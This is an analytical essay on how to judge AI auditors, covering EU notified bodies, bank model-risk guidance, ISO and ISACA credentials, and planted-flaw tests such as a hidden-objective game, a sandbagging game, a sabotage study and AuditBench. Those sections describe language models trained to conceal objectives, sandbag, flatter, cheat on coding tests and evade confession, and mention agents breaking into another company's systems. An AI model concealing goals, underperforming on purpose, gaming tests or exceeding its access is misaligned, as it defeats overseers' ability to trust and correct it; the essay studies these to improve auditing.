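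*Article 31* of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors. Its assessors can't be directly involved in designing or selling high-risk AI, or do consultancy that would compromise their judgement. The body needs liability insurance unless the state accepts liability. It must have "the requisite competence in the specific field" and permanent access to enough staff who know the relevant types of AI system. If it hires outsiders, it needs enough expertise of its own to judge their work.

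A member state that appoints a notified body has to report which types of AI system the body may assess and supply an attestation of its competence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*. The European Union added a list of codes for this purpose in 2026. To assess the X-ray program, a body would need the code for medical devices and probably AIH 0204, which covers systems that process images and video. Generative AI has a single code, AIH 0301. AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies that the other codes leave out, including agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. A customer can see from the codes what a body may assess, but AIH 0204 covers both traffic cameras and chest X-rays, so a body could earn it with experience in only one of them. The medical device code narrows the scope somewhat.

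The Omnibus also allows bodies already appointed under older product laws to assess high-risk AI in the products those laws cover, but only if an authority has already assessed them against Article 31's main rules on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for appointment under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Until then, a medical device body may be relying on an older approval, so its customers should ask what that approval established about its knowledge of AI.

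Many high-risk systems will never go to a notified body. Of the systems the Act lists by use, the codes cover only biometric ones, such as face recognition. They don't cover a bank's loan program, so a customer who hears that the program complies with the Act shouldn't assume that an outsider has checked it.

### Effective challenge in American banks

American bank regulators describe a competent reviewer more usefully. They expect a bank's statistical models to face "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who can understand a model and get it changed. The idea comes from 2011 guidance, which tied it to "incentives, competence, and influence", according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

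The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes effective challenge as "critical analysis conducted by objective experts". They need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. An expert who finds a serious fault in a loan program achieves little if the bank ignores the report. An outside auditor has no standing inside the bank unless the contract grants it, for instance by letting the auditor report directly to the board.

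According to the guidance, reviewers examine a model's design and data, compare its outputs with what happened afterwards, and monitor it for changes. For some models, the regulators consider examining the theory less practical than using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. A reviewer who uses interpretability measures needs to know how feature attributions can mislead. The regulators also say that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on the reviewers' position in the organisation.

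A reviewer who cites experience with this guidance has probably done relevant work, but that experience is not a licence, and the guidance isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model risk management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical models and other AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a typical loan-scoring program but not to a generative chatbot that tells customers about their loans.

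The regulators leave each bank to work out suitable controls for generative and agentic AI under its own risk management. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced plans in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to request information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Auditing a company and auditing a model

Many AI credentials concern AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company has for developing or using AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for these systems, and a company can pay a certification body to check that it meets the standard.

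Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, applies to the certification bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifying management systems. According to the IEC (2025), following it is supposed to support "the demonstration of competence, consistency and reliability".

BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes the certification of AI management systems as a new market that needs its own competence criteria for staff. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, says AI presents unusual challenges in ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. A customer who wants to read the criteria has to buy the full standard, which costs 159 Swiss francs from ISO (2025).

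A management audit may reveal little about a model, as the X-ray program shows. The auditor would ask whether the supplier has a procedure for testing its networks, who is responsible for it, and whether the records show that staff followed it. A supplier of the pneumonia network could answer all three questions well. Its staff could have tested the network on new X-rays from the two training hospitals, as the procedure required, and correctly recorded an AUC of 0.931. Somebody had to run the network on X-rays from Indiana to discover that the AUC fell to 0.815 there.

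A model audit has the opposite weakness, because the supplier may retrain the network next month and the hospital learns little about the new version from an audit of the old one. Good procedures make it more likely that the supplier will test the new version properly. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing a company's safety practices as a whole, because risks also come from its hardware, its governance and the systems it uses only internally. The hospital has reason to want both kinds of audit, but it shouldn't accept a certificate for one as evidence of the other.

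### The certificates on offer

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Anyone who holds its older qualification, Certified Information Systems Auditor, may apply. Holders of certain accounting and internal audit qualifications may also apply if they work in IT audit or IT advice.

ISACA divides the syllabus into three parts. The first covers types of AI model, governance, risk, data protection and regulation. The second covers data management, developing algorithms, security threats, incidents and how to test AI. The third covers using AI to plan audits, collect evidence and write reports, which is a useful skill but doesn't show that an auditor can judge whether a heatmap is faithful.

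ISACA says that people who audit AI must know about models, data science, statistics and mathematics, and that many IT auditors don't understand the technology well. Its certificate is meant to help, and an experienced IT auditor would probably learn a lot from studying for it. But ISACA doesn't describe any exercise that requires candidates to find a fault in a working model.

BSI, the British standards body, offers internal auditor and lead auditor qualifications for ISO/IEC 42001. An internal auditor checks their own organisation, and a lead auditor runs an audit team. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 Auditor Qualifications* describes a rolling three-year certification programme, open to people who qualify, that looks at how they apply their training and keep it up to date. Certification is better evidence than a single course, but it covers practice in auditing management systems. BSI's examples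 of what an auditor might find are cost savings, less waste and greater sustainability. BSI doesn't describe testing auditors on a faulty model.

| Credential | Who holds it | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body status | An organisation | A member state has accepted its independence and competence for certain types of AI | How many faults it finds |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company under audit | The company has an AI management system that meets the standard | Whether any particular model works |
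| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | An individual | Training in how to audit such management systems | Whether the holder can test a model |
| Advanced in AI Audit | An individual | An audit background and broad knowledge of AI | Whether the holder can find a fault in a real model |

The governance specialist Cari Miller described these credentials in similarly modest terms. At a May 2025 conference reported in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), she said that an ISO 42001 auditor's certificate shows that she understands conflicts of interest, can develop a targeted evaluation and knows which controls to test. She had largely taught herself the subject, and said, "There's no university course for this." She thought that people who assess performance need to be data scientists, while those who assess governance might be organisational psychologists.

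Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, set a higher standard at the same event. He thought anyone who checks an AI system should at least have used such systems and helped build them. EY gives its staff this experience by trying AI on its own internal systems first. Building systems is better evidence than reading about them, but it doesn't prove skill at finding faults. The professional data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed more than half of the problems present.

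### Proposals to accredit auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a new accreditation programme for people who audit the most advanced AI systems. It would have several tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities. This fits the evidence better than one general certificate, because someone who can check a chain of reasoning may know nothing about information security. If an organisation lacks the expertise for an audit, they suggest it subcontract or form a consortium.

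They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could punish bad auditors, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of audits and auditors. This might do the most to reveal skill, since the assessors would look at the auditors' work.

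The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company more broadly. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

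An assurance level describes an audit, so a customer can learn little from it about the auditor. A highly accredited auditor could do an AAL-1 audit, and a weak auditor with deep access could still miss a fault.

These proposals must also deal with a conflict between skill and independence. If James is right, good auditors need experience building AI, and many people get that experience by working for AI companies. Article 31 bars a notified body's assessors from being directly involved in developing high-risk AI. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. A long period would protect independence, but the auditor's knowledge would grow outdated in the meantime.

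### What auditors should disclose about themselves

Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation report include an audit card, a standard summary of who did the work and under what conditions. The card would describe the auditors' expertise and background, including any accreditation and earlier evaluations. It would also explain how they were chosen, who paid them, what access, time and computing power they had, and whether anyone independent reviewed their methods. To protect privacy, the auditors could describe their team's background without naming individuals.

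Suppose a card for the X-ray audit lists two engineers and a statistician, chosen and paid by the supplier, with five days of white-box access. The hospital can see that nobody on the team is likely to know what a chest drain is for, and can ask for a radiologist to join them. A certificate for each of the three would not have prompted that request.

Staufer and colleagues reviewed 20 reports and gave them an average score of 0.75 out of 2 for information about the auditors. A January 2024 report by Apollo Research, a specialist testing organisation, scored 2 for its account of what it tested and how, but 0 for information about the testers. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model scored 2 for information about the testers. These scores measure disclosure, so they don't show that Meta had the better testers. Rules may not fill these gaps soon, because most of the 21 governance frameworks the team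 examined lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

### Should auditors need a licence?

One argument for licensing is that most customers can't judge an auditor's skill. Licensing could at least exclude people who know nothing about AI, have no insurance or also work for the supplier. It would also give customers somewhere to complain. Auditors who carelessly issued a clean report could lose the right to work, whereas today they might lose one client. The licensing body could also investigate failures and warn other auditors about the faults their colleagues had missed.

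Under *Article 37* of the European law, the Commission investigates when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. Dan Howl of BCS, the British professional body for IT, has suggested that a chartered institute could help make individual practitioners accountable to employers, regulators and the public. Miller expects insurers to encourage accountability too, by refusing to cover companies that don't get certain checks done.

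One objection is that the syllabus would soon be out of date. The American bank guidance lasted 15 years, and its replacement leaves out generative AI. Research can also change the right answers, as it did for Guided Backpropagation and the randomisation test. Verma and colleagues point out that AI auditing lacks the standard tools and metrics of financial auditing, so examiners would struggle to agree on what to test.

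A licence could also keep out people needed for an audit, and few people are able to audit the most advanced systems as it is. An interpretability researcher or a radiologist can't apply for ISACA's certificate without first getting an audit or accounting qualification. That is reasonable for a certificate in advanced auditing, but it would be a bad rule for deciding who may examine the X-ray program. Brundage and colleagues propose that the AI evaluation community set up its own accreditation programme, which would give existing auditors some say over their future competitors.

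I worry most that customers would trust licensed auditors more than their skill justifies. Verma and colleagues quote an older description of auditing as turning something untrustworthy into a form "that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". A licence could make the public comfortable without improving detection rates much. In the earlier example of 100 hospital programs, raising the weaker auditor's detection rate from 20% to 30% would lower the chance that a program with a clean report is flawed only from about 9% to about 8%. The licence might well raise customers' trust by more than that improvement warrants.

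On balance, licensing makes most sense for things an official can verify from records, such as insurance, payments and conflicts of interest. It makes less sense as a guarantee of skill, unless candidates must find faults in real systems for each kind of evidence they want to judge, and repeat this every few years. Unlicensed researchers should remain free to publish what they find. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety research that follows established best practices.

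### Questions for an auditor with a certificate

The hospital can learn more from a certificate by asking about it.

1. **Who holds it?** It may belong to the auditor, the auditor's firm or the supplier. A notified body should also be able to say which codes it has.
2. **What did you have to do to get it?** Attending a course, answering written questions and finding a fault in a working model are very different achievements. The auditor should be able to describe the exam or show a sample.
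3. **When did you last renew it, and what had changed?** An auditor of language models whose training predates written chains of reasoning has some catching up to do.
4. **How would you check that our heatmap depends on what the network learned?** A good answer includes the randomisation test. For other evidence, the hospital can ask about the matching check.
5. **Which checks will you do yourself, and who will do the rest?** The names should include someone who knows chest X-rays.
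6. **Can you show us a serious fault you found, and tell us about one you missed?** Confidentiality may limit the details, but an experienced auditor should have examples of both.
7. **Have you built systems like this one, and for whom?** The answer bears on both skill and independence.
8. **What could be wrong with the program that your audit wouldn't find?** An auditor who can't think of anything probably hasn't understood the program.
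9. **If you get this wrong, who can we complain to, and what can they do?** If nobody can withdraw the certificate, the hospital will need to rely on the contract and the auditor's insurance.

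## Testing auditors on planted flaws

The hospital could test candidates on planted flaws before it hires anyone to examine its X-ray program. Researchers have run several such tests since 2025, mostly with flaws planted in language models, and the auditors have often done badly even with plenty of time and information.

### How to run the test

An organiser could take a chest X-ray network that works well, make 20 copies and plant a serious flaw in ten of them. She could train one copy on X-rays in which nearly all the pneumonia cases come from one hospital, so that it learns to recognise the hospital. She could train another to overlook pneumonia in women. The other ten copies, the controls, would get a similar amount of extra training but no flaw. Without controls, an auditor who reported a flaw in every system would get full marks.

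The organiser also has to check that each flaw took hold and is the one she meant to plant. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three biases in language models that answer medical questions. One model favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. The team tested each model on two sets of questions that differed only in whether they mentioned the relevant sex, age or race. A model with the intended bias gives the biased answer often when the question mentions that trait and rarely when it doesn't. A model that gives the answer equally often in both sets may have a different flaw, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in everybody.

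The auditor must not know which copies have flaws or how the organiser planted them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the British AI Security Institute in which a referee kept the auditors apart from the people who prepared the models. The auditors were not allowed to look at the training data or try to work out which public model each one came from, and they had to report anything they learned by accident. They also were not allowed to compare the suspect models with one another, because a real auditor usually has only one.

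The scoring rules should be set before the auditor starts. To win the institute's game outright, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each flawed model was flawed, and no more than 50% confident that any sound model was flawed. They also had to give evidence that the referee could follow. The evidence matters because an auditor can suspect the right system for the wrong reason. The number of guesses matters too, since an auditor with ten guesses at a flaw is more likely to find it by luck.

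### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known test of this kind is a 2025 game at Anthropic, which Samuel Marks and colleagues reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high marks from a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

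The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies. A team that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* This suggests that access made a large difference, which is unsurprising because training data can contain direct clues to what a model learned.

The game shows much less about skill. To compare skill, the organisers would have had to give teams of different ability the same access, preferably many times. Here the team without access might have been the best of the four. The teams also audited only one model, and it had a flaw. Taylor and colleagues note that the game had no sound models to catch auditors who are too quick to report something. The result therefore doesn't show how often the three successful teams would have raised a false alarm.

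### Adding sound systems

The AI Security Institute's game had five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid some of their abilities. Two of the three that weren't sandbagging had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages mid-argument. One of the sandbagging models also had an odd habit, so an odd habit alone didn't show whether a model was sandbagging.

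Three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models. They could read the models' answers, try different instructions and examine internal activity, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three sound models was sandbagging, and they wrote that the only model fit for use was Cedar, which was a sandbagger.

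The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer made its hidden ability reappear, so they caught it. They also cleared one of the sound models. But they lost confidence in their only earlier success, identifying Oak as a sandbagger, and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would probably have exposed Oak, but the auditors had run out of time to try it on the relevant task. The method can also raise the scores of sound models, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding something.

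In an earlier trial, the institute used five simpler models that nobody had tried very hard to disguise. Reading the models' answers and varying the instructions mostly worked, although the auditors still missed one sandbagger. The institute would have thought much more highly of its methods if it had stopped after that trial.

### Does experience help?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 25 auditors of varying experience, and Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report the test in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. The auditors examined records of research on AI models, a task close to checking an evaluation report. One researcher had carried out ten projects honestly, then repeated nine of them with deliberate faults that changed the conclusions. Three of the nine had two faulty versions, so there were 12 sabotaged projects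 and ten honest ones.

For each project, the auditors had the final report, the code, a log of the work and two audits written by an AI model. They could also run their own experiments for free. After 90 minutes of active work, they gave a probability that the researcher had sabotaged the project and up to five guesses at how. They knew that about half the projects were sabotaged.

The AUC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have been no better than chance at telling the two kinds of project apart. If a probability of 50% or more counts as a report of sabotage, they reported it in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects (a detection rate of 55%) and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones (a false-alarm rate of 35%). The 55% overstates how well they found the sabotage, because they identified any of the faults that mattered most to the conclusion, even in part, in only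 23 of those 55 audits. At least seven of the 30 correct reports therefore came from auditors who had missed every major fault.

Auditors who found one fault did not always find others. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified a major fault and the fifth partly identified it, but none noticed the other two.

Fifteen of the auditors described their background in machine learning and AI safety, which ranged from none to a major publication or at least a year in industry. Those with more experience didn't clearly perform better. Practice didn't clearly help either, although the auditors learned the right answer after each audit. The study doesn't settle whether experience helps, because some of the experience categories contained only one or two people, and each auditor saw different projects. Shenoy and colleagues think that people with more research experience in AI safety might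 do significantly better. Several current AI models working alone probably identified more of the faults than the people did.

### Good tools and the people who use them

Human tests are slow, and the same people can't repeat one after learning the answers. AuditBench avoids these problems by using an AI agent as the investigator, which makes it a better test of tools than of people. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or agreeing with users who are wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

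The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. Tools that produced good evidence by themselves often didn't raise that figure, although the team had expected them to. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. In text completion, the audited model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user, which can reveal things it would conceal in conversation. The investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, and its success rate was about the same with the tool as without it. Success rose to 58% when a second AI model wrote a varied set of texts for the audited model to continue and ran them all automatically, so the investigator no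 longer had to think of good inputs.

In other cases the tool distracted investigators from better leads. In one condition, investigators received summaries of conversations that another program had held with the model. They questioned the model themselves about a third as often as investigators without summaries. They found excessive agreement with users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without summaries, but they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60.

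The investigator could also miss the meaning of good evidence. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passed the tests. A tool that splits the model's internal activity into features gave a strong hint by pointing to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

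People may use tools better than this agent, a fairly small model, but the data scientists who misread charts in Kaur and colleagues' study also had trouble turning evidence into a diagnosis. The test has to include the auditor using the tool, because a supplier can show that its heatmap method can reveal a fault without showing that the hospital's auditor would notice it.

AuditBench also plants a flaw in every model, so it can't measure how often investigators report a flaw in a model that has none. An investigator who makes nine wrong guesses and one right one counts as successful, although a company would have to check all ten.

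### What access, data and computing power buy

Two equally skilled auditors can get very different scores if one has more information or computing power. Goyal and colleagues studied this by training small neural networks as simulated auditors, each for a single auditing task. They varied how much of the target model the auditor had access to, how many questions or examples it got, and its computing power, which they measured by the auditor's size.

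The first task was to estimate how far apart a program's average predictions are for two groups, such as men and women. Estimates improved mostly with more questions and a larger auditor. With the larger auditors, going from four questions to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the program's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the program's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate each group's average accurately.

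In the second task, a dishonest company sometimes answered a question with the program's output for a different input. An auditor who saw only the program's yes-or-no answers had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however much data or computing power the auditor had. Access to the program's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, adding the network's last layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first layer raised it by another 0.05.

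Results on the third task, detecting lies by large language models, fell between those on the other two. An auditor trained on 3,000 replies without access to the model's internals had an average AUC of 0.90. With access to a single layer, the average was 0.92 after only 100 replies and 0.98 after 3,000. Adding more layers helped very little.

These figures were for the kind of lie the auditors had trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a harmful question, the average AUC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data usually lowered the AUC on these other kinds slightly, probably because the auditors had learned clues specific to the first kind. Human auditors who practise on one kind of planted flaw might develop the same weakness.

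The simulated auditors were networks, so the study can't show how much a skilled person would gain from each resource. It does show that auditors must have the same resources to be compared fairly, and that these should match the real job. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and they could not question the main model involved. An auditor's score from a month with full access would poorly predict what that auditor could find under such conditions.

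### What a clean report is worth

Once a test has measured detection and false-alarm rates, Bayes' rule turns them into the chance that a system with a clean report is flawed. Let *b* be the share of systems with a serious hidden flaw, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Flawed systems with a clean report make up a share *b*(1 − *d*) of all systems, and sound ones with a clean report make up (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*). So

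chance of a flaw after a clean report = *b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

As an illustration, suppose 10% of systems have a serious hidden flaw and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If the auditor detects 40% of flaws, the chance is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.060 / 0.915 = 6.6%

If the auditor detects 90%, it is

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.010 / 0.865 = 1.2%

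The program is more than five times as likely to be flawed after the weaker auditor's clean report as after the stronger one's.

The hospital must also estimate *b*, which it can't get from the test. If 30% of programs are flawed, a clean report from the weaker auditor leaves a 21% chance of a flaw, and one from the stronger auditor leaves 4%. An auditor who detects flaws at the same rate as he raises false alarms provides no information, because (1 − *d*) and (1 − *f*) are then equal and the chance of a flaw after a clean report is still *b*.

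The auditors in the Redwood test weren't far from that. With a detection rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 35%, a clean report would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 7%, and a report of a flaw would raise it to about 15%. False alarms become a bigger problem as flaws become rarer. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, 10,000 audits would produce about 55 correct reports of sabotage and 3,435 false ones. The calculation assumes auditors would behave as they did when they expected half the projects to be sabotaged. People who rarely see a flaw might well report fewer of both real flaws and false alarms, so their rates on the job may differ from their rates in a test where half the systems are flawed.

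### When two auditors are better than one

The hospital might hire two auditors who each detect 40% of flaws. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of flaws. If they miss the same flaws, the pair still misses 60%, so the second audit catches nothing new. In the example above, two clean reports would leave a 4.2% chance of a flaw if the auditors' misses and false alarms were independent, but 6.6% if the auditors always agreed.

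Two auditors' errors can be correlated even if they work separately. Suppose half of all flaws are obvious enough that each auditor finds 80% of them, and neither auditor can detect the other half. Each then finds 40% of all flaws. If their misses among the obvious flaws are independent, together they find 96% of those flaws and none of the others, so they miss 52% of all flaws. They would miss only 36% if their errors were independent across all flaws.

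Auditors in the Redwood results seem to have often missed the same faults. A single auditor scored 25.2% on major faults, with half credit for partly identifying a fault. If auditors' errors were independent, pairs would have scored about 44% and groups of three about 58%, but Shenoy and colleagues found 37.9% and 45.4%. The comparison is rough because of the half credits. Combining every human audit of a project gave a score of only 50%.

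Extra auditors still helped a good deal, and possibly more than extra time. The combined findings of three people who each worked for 30 minutes scored 39.0%, while one person's findings after 90 minutes scored 25.2%. However, all these combined scores assume that somebody can pick the right diagnosis out of several, which the researchers could do because they knew the answers. The auditors' confidence was little help in choosing, with a median of 30% for correct suggestions and 20% for the rest. A hospital that rejects a program whenever any auditor reports a flaw will also get more false alarms. With two independent auditors, the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to nearly 10%.

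For the second audit, the hospital should look for someone likely to miss different things, such as a statistician if the first auditor was a radiologist. A planted-flaw test can check this if it records which flaws each auditor found. Two auditors who each find six of ten flaws might find all ten between them, or the same six.

### How many flaws the test needs

An auditor who finds every planted flaw in a short test may still miss many other flaws. If the auditor detects each flaw independently with probability *d*, the chance of finding all *n* flaws is *dⁿ*. The usual 95% confidence standard rules out any detection rate for which this chance is below 5%, so the lowest rate that remains is 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten flaws out of ten, this is about 0.74, so the result supports a detection rate of only about 74% or more. Supporting a rate of at least 95% takes 59 out of 59.

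| Flaws planted | Flaws found | Detection rate supported (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 9 | 61% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 93 | 92 | 95% |

By this standard, a team that found the one hidden objective in Anthropic's game showed a detection rate of at least 5%. Finding both sandbaggers in the AI Security Institute's game would have shown a rate of at least 22%. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the Institute's game, say it was too small to estimate detection rates.

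By the same arithmetic, an auditor has to clear 59 out of 59 sound systems to support a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. Together with the 59 flawed systems, a full test therefore needs 118. At 90 minutes each, as in the Redwood test, the auditing would take 177 hours. At 32 person-hours each, the average in the first phase of the institute's game, it would take 3,776 hours, or about two years of work for one person. Few auditors would agree to do that much work before they had a contract.

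The hospital can learn something useful from far fewer planted flaws. Suppose it plants ten and requires an auditor to find at least eight. An auditor who detects 90% of flaws has a 93% chance of passing, and one who detects 40% has about a 1% chance. A test this small can screen out auditors whose clean reports are worth very little, though it can't certify excellence. The hospital could then combine the results with those from later tests, as long as the auditor's methods and staff stay much the same.

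The flaws must be different enough to count separately. Fifty-nine copies of the X-ray network that all rely on the same metal token are closer to one flaw than to 59, because an auditor who thinks of the token will catch them all. The organiser also has to keep the systems secret and replace them regularly. If a certificate used the same ten networks every year, candidates could soon pass by learning the flaws from earlier candidates.

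### Are planted flaws like real ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in kind. Good evidence supports this objection. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by taking a finished language model and training it a little longer on examples of that behaviour alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with the originals while both read the first few words of random web pages. Even on this unrelated text, the difference in internal activity revealed the subject of the extra training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference showed signs of cakes and cookery.

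An AI investigator with these readings was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. An auditor could do very well on such a test by noticing that somebody had tampered with the model, but a flaw that arose by accident during ordinary training might leave no such trace. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the extra training mostly removed the traces, though the model sometimes learned the planted behaviour less well. The odd habits in the AI Security Institute's sound models are another remedy, because evidence of tampering no longer identifies the flawed models if the sound ones have also had extra training.

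How the organiser plants a flaw can greatly affect how hard it is to find, even when the resulting behaviour is the same. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read internal activity worked much better on some of these models than on others. The quirks were often harder to find when the team had worked them into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. They were generally much harder to find when a model had picked them up by training on another model's conversations.

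Planting a flaw crudely can also make it harder to find than it should be. Wang and colleagues examined models that an earlier team had trained to follow a secret rule about whether to buy a car. The training had taught the models to answer only yes or no, so they gave no reason when an auditor asked for one. Retraining them more carefully made their conversation and reasoning more natural. Where it improved their general ability most, one tool for reading internal activity also became better at recovering the rule. Across the quirky models that Szablewski and colleagues had built, that tool also tended to work better on the more natural ones. A low score on planted flaws may therefore partly reflect damage to the models.

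Tests on the institute's sandbagging models could overstate or understate how hard it is to catch a model that sandbags without being trained to. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never wrote out a plan to do so. If a model developed this behavior without such training, its written reasoning might contain the plan, making it easier to catch, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

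AuditBench gives some reason to doubt that tests with planted flaws rank auditors and tools correctly, let alone score them accurately. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On one of the easier groups, tools for examining a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by almost four percentage points, so a test on only the easier group would have favored tools that made investigators less successful on the harder models.

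A good test therefore needs flaws of several kinds, planted in several ways, and the organiser should check that the altered systems otherwise behave normally. It should also include natural flaws that came to light later. For example, the pneumonia network learned to rely on the hospital without anyone planting that flaw. An organiser could train new networks on similarly unbalanced data and let them learn shortcuts in the same way, but the shortcut should be a different one because the auditor may have read about the original case. No test can measure an auditor's detection rate for kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of yet.

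The organiser should report results separately for each group of flaws, because an average can hide a serious weakness. An auditor who finds 18 of 20 flaws planted in one way and 6 of 20 planted in another has found 60% overall. If the hospital doesn't know which group its own program resembles, it would be safer to assume a detection rate of 30%.

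## Keeping expert reviewers from deferring to the machine

An auditor who finds most planted flaws working alone may find fewer when an AI tool reports no flaws. This is automation bias, and experts show it too. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors deliberately wrong advice and count how many diagnoses get worse.

### What wrong advice does to doctors

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians were right 73% of the time on their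 own and 75.9% with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% with predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The clinicians were answering a survey and might be more careful, or more rushed, with a real patient.

Two-thirds of them hadn't known that an AI model could be biased against certain groups of patients, so ignorance might explain the result. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on large language models, which included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. The other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the doctors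 could ignore the recommendations and use other sources.

The doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If all the harm came from the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

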